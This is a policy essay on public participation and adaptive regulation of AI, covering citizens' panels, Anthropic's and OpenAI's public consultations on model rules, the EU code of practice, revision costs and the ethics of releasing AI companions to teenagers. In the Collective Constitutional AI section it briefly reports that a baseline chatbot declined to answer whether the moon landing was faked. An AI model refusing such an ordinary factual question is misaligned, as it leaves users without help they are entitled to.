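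The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a standing panel since 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months, and a third of them step down every six months. The panel chooses subjects for citizens' assemblies and follows up on their results. The regional parliament must debate each assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them.

One-off input can be enough for a one-time decision, such as where to build a bridge, but policymakers expect to revise rules for AI companions. If officials in 2031 relied on advice from an assembly that met in 2026, they would be applying it to products its members had never seen. Complaint channels provide continuing input, but like incident databases they tend to miss gradual harms. A standing panel can return to the question every year, and unlike panel survey respondents, its members also discuss whether the rules should change.

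### A constitution from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The organizers wanted the sample to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but they excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

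Participants used a modified version of Polis, an opinion-mapping website. The organizers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The organizers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not satisfy, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

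The software identified two groups of people who tended to vote alike, and gave each statement the score

share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A contains four-fifths of the participants. A statement supported by 90% of group A and 50% of group B has 82% support overall but scores only 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5). A statement supported by 70% of each group ranks higher, with a score of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). The method protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also favours statements that nobody much objects to. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the "constitution", or list of principles, that Anthropic already used to train Claude.

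They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well in maths and language as the other model. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

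This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules for a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about what they would want when rules conflict, because Huang and colleagues did not ask them to choose between, say, a kind answer and a blunt one. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

Anthropic was free to reject everything the project produced. In March 2024 it said it had added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents as the company's own vision of Claude's values and behaviour.

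### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI was already selling its models when it asked the public about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants them to behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI selected prompts on which reasonable people might disagree.

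An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time. If a match means putting two answers in the same order, random guessing would achieve 50%. The model had also been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that data rather than the Spec.

The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To find possible changes to the Spec, OpenAI used an automated system to search the rankings and explanations for patterns, and a researcher read the responses. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated system missed this. Organizers therefore have to read people's reasons as well as count their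 votes if they want to learn what people know.

OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), they changed the guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica. OpenAI explains that participants had judged single answers without considering wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a sensible reason not to follow the rankings automatically. But the company could have explained those risks to the participants and asked them again. It also never showed them the final proposals.

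OpenAI also says that it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's higher-ranking rules, so the public had the most influence over the lower-ranking ones. By February 2025, OpenAI had already run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and it says it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. Drafting began in September 2024. Euronews (2025) reports that the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the code, and the Commission says nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting. According to a closing letter from the Commission's AI Office, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the process involved more than 1,400 participants,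 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses to three drafts.

Access differed greatly among the participants counted in these totals. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that the companies developing the models had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, while about 350 other organizations did not. At the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants needed permission to speak and could not write comments, but they could react with emojis. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

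The second draft separated risks that companies had to assess from those they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination be moved to the weaker category, and the third draft moved it. No other group is known to have had comparable access, though the timing does not prove that lobbying caused the change.

The final text of July 2025 only partly reflected what the companies wanted. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) report that it dropped the two categories and kept outside evaluation of the most capable models. It also requires companies to examine whether other risks, including those to mental health, are serious enough to count as systemic. But it lost its protection for whistleblowers, and Torchio and Goodgeri still want discrimination added to the list of risks. They call the code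 an acceptable compromise. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies and campaigners, says the code reflects most of its recommendations.

The power to reject the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gave participants more influence over it than numbers did. The Commission and national governments could decline to endorse the code, and companies could decline to sign it, as Meta did. Civil society groups could only leave the process, as Reporters Without Borders did. Google correctly complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. But a refusal by Google would have damaged a voluntary code far more than objections from a hundred small organizations. Officials needed the companies to accept the code, so they had a strong reason to give them extra attention, at the expense of everyone else's right to a say.

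There is a case for giving developers some separate meetings, since they understand the models and a code can't protect anyone if no developer signs it. That does not justify withholding the minutes. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the other participants were promised the minutes but never received them.

A member of the European Parliament later complained that the code seemed to excuse companies from part of the Act's duty to record their models' energy use. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records that the Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked for a meeting by 20 March 2026. She can demand an explanation but cannot rewrite the code, which is next due for review by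 2027.

### Larger and longer exercises in 2026

Anthropic ran the largest exercise of 2026 in asking people about AI, by number of participants. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and that many wanted more time for life outside work. One worker in Colombia said AI had made it possible to cook with a parent instead of finishing tasks. Answers like this could help a company understand what its customers value. But the participants were all users, so the survey could not show how AI had affected people who avoid it. The survey also gave participants no decision to make. Anthropic alone chooses what to do with the answers, and the report's foreword uses them to illustrate AI's benefits.

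A European Citizens' Panel held deeper discussions with far fewer people, though its subject was democracy in general and technology was only one part. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that around 150 citizens finished three months of discussion on 21 November. The Commission says the recommendations will inform its work, but it can refuse any of them. Only two weeks have passed, so it is too early to look for results.

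In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang make the more ambitious proposal of a world citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, on how fast AI should advance. They compare the race between AI developers to a stag hunt, in which each hunter would rather help catch a stag than settle for a hare, but will go after the hare if the others seem likely to give up. Developers might likewise slow down if they were confident that their rivals would too. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own thresholds, cannot provide that confidence, so Landemore and Tang want a witness whom all sides can trust.

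An assembly could show that people in rival countries want the same thing, which might make it easier for their governments to agree. It could not discover whether a laboratory was secretly training a larger model, so a plan for developers to slow down together would still depend on inspection. The plan would also fail if some developer preferred to win the race.

### Objections and replies

Organized interests tend to dominate open consultations because each member has more at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five companies €10 million each and give 100 million people €1 each in benefits. The total benefit is twice the cost, but each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone else has reason to read the draft. Choosing participants by lottery and paying them for their time help, since a company cannot arrange to be picked. Lobbyists can still try to influence which experts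 brief the participants and what officials do afterwards, so organizers should publish the briefings and the records of private meetings.

Participants also get tired. Some civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the entire drafting of the European code, often with short deadlines. Rotating the members of a standing panel spreads the work, and organizers can save members' time by asking only about decisions that are still open. But with rotation, no member serves long enough to observe a decade of change, so officials would also need a long-running survey.

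Members of a panel in 2026 can say how they would judge an effect of AI companions before they have lived through it, and without having to predict it. Officials could ask them whether they would accept a 15% fall in time with friends if loneliness also fell by 15%, and use the answers to decide in advance what result should prompt a rule change.

Officials would need to consult people repeatedly, because people's standards may change along with their lives. Adults who grew up with AI companions might see nothing wrong with having two friends instead of five. If a panel in 2046 accepted a result that a panel in 2026 had called a disaster, officials would know that values had changed, but they would still have to decide whose judgement to follow.

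Consultation can also make a decision look participatory when someone has already made it. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein called it tokenism when people can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. For example, a company might invite teenagers to discuss its one-hour limit after building it, when only the colour of the timer can still change. The late workshop on the European code came close to this. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that token participation leaves critics with a bad choice, because staying lends the process their approval but leaving may make the result worse.

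A consultation can be meaningful even if the organizer keeps the final say. OpenAI rejected some proposals, but it changed its rules in response to others and published some of its reasons. A useful test is whether participants' answers could have changed the decision. Organizers can make this easier to check by stating beforehand which parts are open and promising a reasoned reply to each recommendation by a set date, much as the Belgian parliament must. An outside body can also criticize organizers who consult poorly. ClientEarth, an environmental campaign group, reports that the European Ombudswoman criticized the Commission over a law unrelated to AI, after it held meetings that industry representatives dominated and that effectively excluded most civil society groups.

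No method can consult people who have not been born, so some governments appoint someone to represent them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organizers asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060, and these groups gave more weight to long-term needs than groups speaking for the present did. Both approaches can make people take the future more seriously, but they rely on today's guesses about what later generations will want. A standing panel can eventually hear from those generations directly, for example by recruiting teenagers in 2046, though their views will make a practical difference only if earlier decisions have left them something they can still change.

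## What flexible rules cost and who pays

Revising a rule takes money and effort, often from people who do not benefit from the change. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) recommends adaptive governance but lists four dangers: too little oversight, too little depth, uncertainty for businesses, and regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules.

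All four problems have since appeared to some degree. Oversight weakened when EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties and when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The Act's first annual review lacked depth because officials relied mostly on news reports of incidents. For months, businesses did not know whether the postponed duties would begin in August 2026. The evidence of regulatory capture is weaker. Model developers had privileged access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice, but the final text gave them only part of what they wanted.

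Flexible rules did not cause all of this, since legislators could have postponed the duties just as easily in a law without review clauses.

Reuel and Undheim suggest outside review boards to improve oversight, and scheduled periods of analysis and public consultation to add depth. Both measures would probably help, but they take time, and Reuel and Undheim count speed among the main advantages of adaptive governance.

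### Investment when rules may change

Quasi-option value gives officials a reason to avoid irreversible choices, and it gives companies the same reason when a rule may change. Suppose a firm can spend 10 on an age-checking system that will earn 16 if the current rule survives next year's review and nothing if it does not. If the rule has a 70% chance of surviving, investing now is worth

0.7 × 16 − 10 = 1.2

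If the firm waits, it loses 2 of the earnings but invests only if the rule survives. Waiting is worth

0.7 × (14 − 10) = 2.8

So the firm waits, even though investing now would pay on average.

Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, found that firms in the United States invest less when policy is more uncertain. They used an index that combines newspaper coverage, the number of tax laws about to expire and disagreement among economic forecasters. According to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), Gulen and Ion estimate that when uncertainty doubles, quarterly investment rates fall by about 8.7% on average. The effect grows for four or five quarters and can last for eight. It is stronger for firms whose investments are hard to reverse.

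A recession could produce the same pattern by making both policy less predictable and investment less attractive. In an International Monetary Fund study of Turkey, Jirasavetakul and Spilimbergo tried to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a recession by comparing sectors. Uncertainty had a larger effect in sectors where more of the investment was irreversible. This rules out causes that affect every sector equally, but a recession may also hit those sectors harder.

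Climate policy is a closer parallel to AI because the uncertainty concerns one field of regulation. In *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior*, Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty about climate policy reduced capital spending, employment and research at American firms in carbon-intensive industries. It also reduced patents, particularly for the clean technologies that climate policy needs. Uncertainty about AI rules might likewise discourage firms from developing better age checks.

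Oxford Economics' *The Cost of Uncertainty* (2026) gives the largest recent estimate, $202 billion of business investment lost or delayed in ten major economies in 2025, but the main cause was American tariffs, so the figure is of little use for judging AI rules. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commissioned the work. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that firms whose share prices respond more strongly to news about AI policy also tend to invest more. This suggests that they have more to lose from unclear rules, but it does not show that they cut investment when rules are unclear.

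However, *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports preliminary findings that places with more active regulation of financial technology, including sandboxes, attract more investment. The regulation may not be the cause, since large financial centres may simply have more of both.

None of these studies compares a rule that has scheduled reviews with one that legislators might change at any time. A schedule could reduce uncertainty, since firms would know when a change might come. Reuel and Undheim therefore recommend regular review periods and published timetables. They also recommend sandboxes, but FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2027 as the deadline for each EU country to have one working, which means that many firms had no sandbox to use.

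Regulators can also limit how much a rule may change. *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty*, which studies Portugal's entry into the European Community in 1986, finds that trade agreements are valuable to exporters even when tariffs are already low or zero. Much of their value comes from ruling out later increases. A regulator could similarly promise that a daily limit on teenagers' use of AI companions will stay between 45 and 90 minutes until 2029, except in an emergency. The promise would give up some flexibility, so it suits details better than the decision whether to allow the product at all.

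Deterring some investment may be useful. Uncertainty mostly discourages irreversible investment, which may include some of the commitments that entrench a technology before anyone knows its effects.

### How often to revise

At each revision, officials gather evidence and draft new text, and companies change their products and retrain their staff. If revisions are too rare, however, the rule falls behind the technology. Suppose each revision costs C, and the yearly loss from an outdated rule starts at zero after a revision and grows by g every year. Over n years the losses add up to gn²/2, so the average yearly cost is

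C/n + gn/2

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

n = √(2C/g)

With C = 3 and g = 1, the best interval is about 2.4 years. If the world changes four times as fast, g is 4 and the best interval is about 1.2 years.

| Years between revisions | Average yearly cost if g = 1 | Average yearly cost if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 10.6 |

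At the slower pace of change, the exact interval between revisions hardly matters, but at the faster pace, revising every five years costs more than twice as much as revising every year. Even if the regulator times every revision perfectly, the faster pace doubles the cost from about 2.4 to 4.9.

The formula assumes that each revision repairs the rule completely, but a regulator needs evidence to do that. If a study of friendship takes three years, a regulator who revises the rule every 1.2 years will do so twice before learning anything from the study. The formula also assumes that losses grow steadily. AI often changes in jumps, and a review triggered by a jump can respond sooner than a scheduled one. Irreversible harm can also occur before the next scheduled revision, even if the interval between revisions is the best on average.

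It also adds everyone's costs together. If the agency pays 1 of the 3 units, companies pay the rest, and the agency considers only its own budget, it will want to revise every 1.4 years. A company that loses nothing when a rule is out of date will never want a revision, even if its users lose a great deal.

Companies do not share the cost equally either. If a revision costs every firm €200,000, that is 2 cents per user for a firm with 10 million users and €10 per user for one with 20,000. Frequent revision therefore favours large companies. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council let all small and medium-sized firms, not just the smallest, meet the Act's quality-management duty in a simplified way. Simplifying paperwork is reasonable, but the simplification should not extend to the safeguards themselves, because a small firm's AI companion can hurt a teenager as badly as a large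 firm's. Regulators can reduce the burden on all firms by grouping minor changes into one revision and accepting either the old or the new version of a rule for a while.

### Staff and data

A regulator cannot learn much without people who understand the technology. Reuel and Undheim say most of this expertise is inside AI companies, partly because few universities can afford the computing power, and that it can go out of date within months. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give its AI Office enough money and permanent expert staff. But this call is in the non-binding preamble, specifies no amount, and leaves the decision to the EU's ordinary budget process.

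Reuel and Undheim propose that governments require perhaps 3% of AI investment to go to governance and safety. They cite a forecast that global AI investment would approach $200 billion by 2025, which would make the share about $6 billion. The percentage is arbitrary, since they take it from the share of national income that the United States spends on all research and development. A levy is still a good idea, because companies would pay for the supervision their products require and the budget would grow with the industry. The companies should not choose who receives the money, since industry-funded research delayed acceptance that everyday exposure to lead from petrol was harmful.

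### Influence over every revision

Every revision gives lobbyists another chance to weaken a rule. If they have a 20% chance of removing a particular protection each time, and nobody ever restores it, the chance that it disappears within five revisions is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A large company can send someone to all five, while a small charity may manage only one. But revisions also give people a chance to regain what they lost, and they are more likely to succeed if someone other than the companies always takes part.

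In the Omnibus, for example, the Commission proposed that companies should no longer have to register AI systems that they themselves judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Two EU privacy bodies it consulted, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warned in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) that this would give companies an incentive to claim the exemption without proper analysis. Legislators kept the duty to register but reduced what companies must enter. They might have kept the duty without this warning, and they weakened the duty on staff knowledge despite the two bodies' objections.

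Some public bodies have the job of commenting on how new laws affect privacy, but none does this for friendship. Governments could fund an office to represent AI users whenever the rules are revised, much as some American states pay advocates to represent households when regulators set electricity prices. The office would need its own technical staff and access to the companies' data. Reuel and Undheim's discussion of regulatory capture is mostly about whether AI systems might one day influence their own regulation, which they admit is speculative. Their earlier suggestion of giving independent experts public money and computing power is more useful, because those experts could check the companies' claims.

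### Stability and the rule of law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described eight ways to fail at making law. One is to change the rules so often that people cannot use them to decide how to act. Fuller thought this did much the same harm as a retroactive law, because people act on one rule and then find that another has taken its place.

How often a rule changes matters less than how much notice people get. Drivers can follow motorway speed limits that change several times a day because a sign shows them the new limit before they reach it. Companies need more time to redesign a product. A rule for AI companions could change every two years without breaching Fuller's principle if companies had a year's notice, but six days' notice would breach it.

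Leaving a rule unchanged can also violate Fuller's principles, because another of his eight failures is demanding the impossible. If the EU had kept its August 2026 deadline for high-risk duties, firms would have had to comply without finished technical standards. That would have been difficult rather than impossible, but it shows that postponing a duty can make a law easier to obey as well as less predictable. The Commission had proposed a movable start date. The EDPB and EDPS asked whether this would undermine legal certainty, and legislators chose fixed dates.

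Lawmakers can best protect people from shifting rules by keeping a law's main duties stable, confining frequent changes to technical details, and never penalizing conduct that was lawful at the time. For example, a duty not to manipulate children could last for decades while officials updated the list of design features that count as manipulation. Small firms and ordinary users would still struggle to follow every update, so regulators should also publish one current version of the rules in plain language.

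### Who paid for the EU's delay

The postponement favoured firms that had not prepared over those that had. For example, two lenders might each need to spend €1 million to make a credit-scoring system comply, and then €300,000 a year to keep it compliant. If one finished in July 2026 and the other had not started by then and waits the full 16 months, the second avoids €400,000 in running costs and, at 5% interest, earns about €67,000 on the unspent €1 million. It can also follow the finished standards, while the first may have to redo some of its work.

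Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were pleased with the delay, although the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August. The early work may not have been wasted, because regulated firms may need similar controls for other reasons. Sheeran (2026), in *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, argues that these industries are ahead of the Act on responsible AI, but this is an opinion article and weak evidence about how most firms fared.

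The delay also gives firms a reason to prepare late next time. If many of them expect another postponement and are not ready in December 2027, officials will again be under pressure to grant one. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that even the firms that waited gained little, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still excessive and the Omnibus only delayed them.

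People whom these systems judge bear a different burden, because they must wait for some of the Act's protections. If a program for ranking job applications rejects someone unfairly in early 2027, the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight will not yet protect her. She can still rely on laws against discrimination, but may find it hard to prove what happened.

Some people will wait much longer than 16 months. The Omnibus confirms that if a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The postponement therefore lets another 16 months of new systems qualify for the exemption. The exemption also discourages companies from redesigning a flawed product, because a significant improvement would bring it under the full rules.

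Legislators could have reduced these costs without forcing firms to comply before the standards were ready. The EDPB and EDPS suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Legislators could also have set an end date for the exemption and promised firms that their good-faith preparation would count for a few years after the standards appeared.

### The public as experimental subjects

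Learning from use also raises a moral problem. If nobody can discover what AI companions do to friendship until teenagers have used them for years, those teenagers are in effect taking part in an experiment. A university would normally need an ethics committee's approval and parents' consent to give companions to 500 teenagers, but a company can usually offer them to five million without either.

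Some philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right word. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, describes Kroes's argument that the usual idea of experimental control loses its meaning when the experiment takes place in society. But the word sets a useful standard. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* points out in a study of biofuels that it suggests someone can stop or adjust the technology and people can withdraw. A release with no comparison group and nobody assigned to learn from it exposes people to the risks of an experiment without producing much knowledge.

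Informed consent is the usual safeguard in medicine, but van de Poel (2015) explains in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* why it does not work well for such technology. Nobody can identify everyone a technology will affect or inform them of effects that are still unknown, and each of them would have a veto. He therefore derives 16 conditions from the broader principles of medical ethics and compares these conditions with three codes for research on human beings. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* has since applied his framework to AI at work. The table applies it to a typical AI companion that teenagers can use.

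| Condition | Does the AI companion meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Avoiding harm** | |
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits | No. Longer trials with adults could have come first |
| 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with privacy protected | Partly. The company sees conversations but not friendships |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Partly. It can change the product quickly but may not want to |
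| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonable | Partly. Filters help, but teenagers can lie about their age |
| 5. Deliberate, gradual growth | No. Companies often open a service to whole countries at once |
| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Partly. Software is easy to change, but attachment is not |
| 7. No damage to resilience | Unknown. It fails if teenagers lose friends they would need in a crisis |
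| **Doing good** | |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Yes. Some short studies found less loneliness |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | No. Nobody has to measure the effect on friendship |
| **Respecting autonomy** | |
| 10. Informed subjects | Partly. Most know it is a machine, but few know how little research exists |
| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | No. Some laws set safeguards, but companies rarely need approval |
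| 12. Influence for subjects over the experiment | No. Teenagers can complain but have no say in its design |
| 13. Freedom to withdraw | Partly. Users can leave, but their friends cannot escape the effects |
| **Justice** | |
| 14. Protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people | Partly. Safeguards exist but vary between products |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Unknown. Lonely teenagers may get most of both |
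| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | No. Nobody can return lost years, and gradual harm is hard to prove |

The companion clearly meets only one of the 16 conditions and fails six. Van de Poel calls his list a first attempt, so failing one condition does not necessarily make a release unacceptable. Companies and governments could correct five of the six failures fairly cheaply by beginning with adults, admitting teenagers in stages, naming someone to measure the effects, having a legislature approve the arrangement, and giving teenagers seats on the body that can stop it.

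Delay also raises a moral problem, because some lonely teenagers might benefit from an AI companion now. That is a good reason to let some of them join a supervised trial early, but it does little to justify releasing the product to everyone without any way to learn whether it helps.

The same conditions apply to government experiments. A lottery that introduces a limit on AI companions in half of a country's regions also makes teenagers into subjects, and most of them cannot opt out. It would do better than an ordinary release on approval, monitoring and responsibility, but not on reversibility. If the limit turned out to protect teenagers, nobody could undo the harm to those in regions that waited a year for it.
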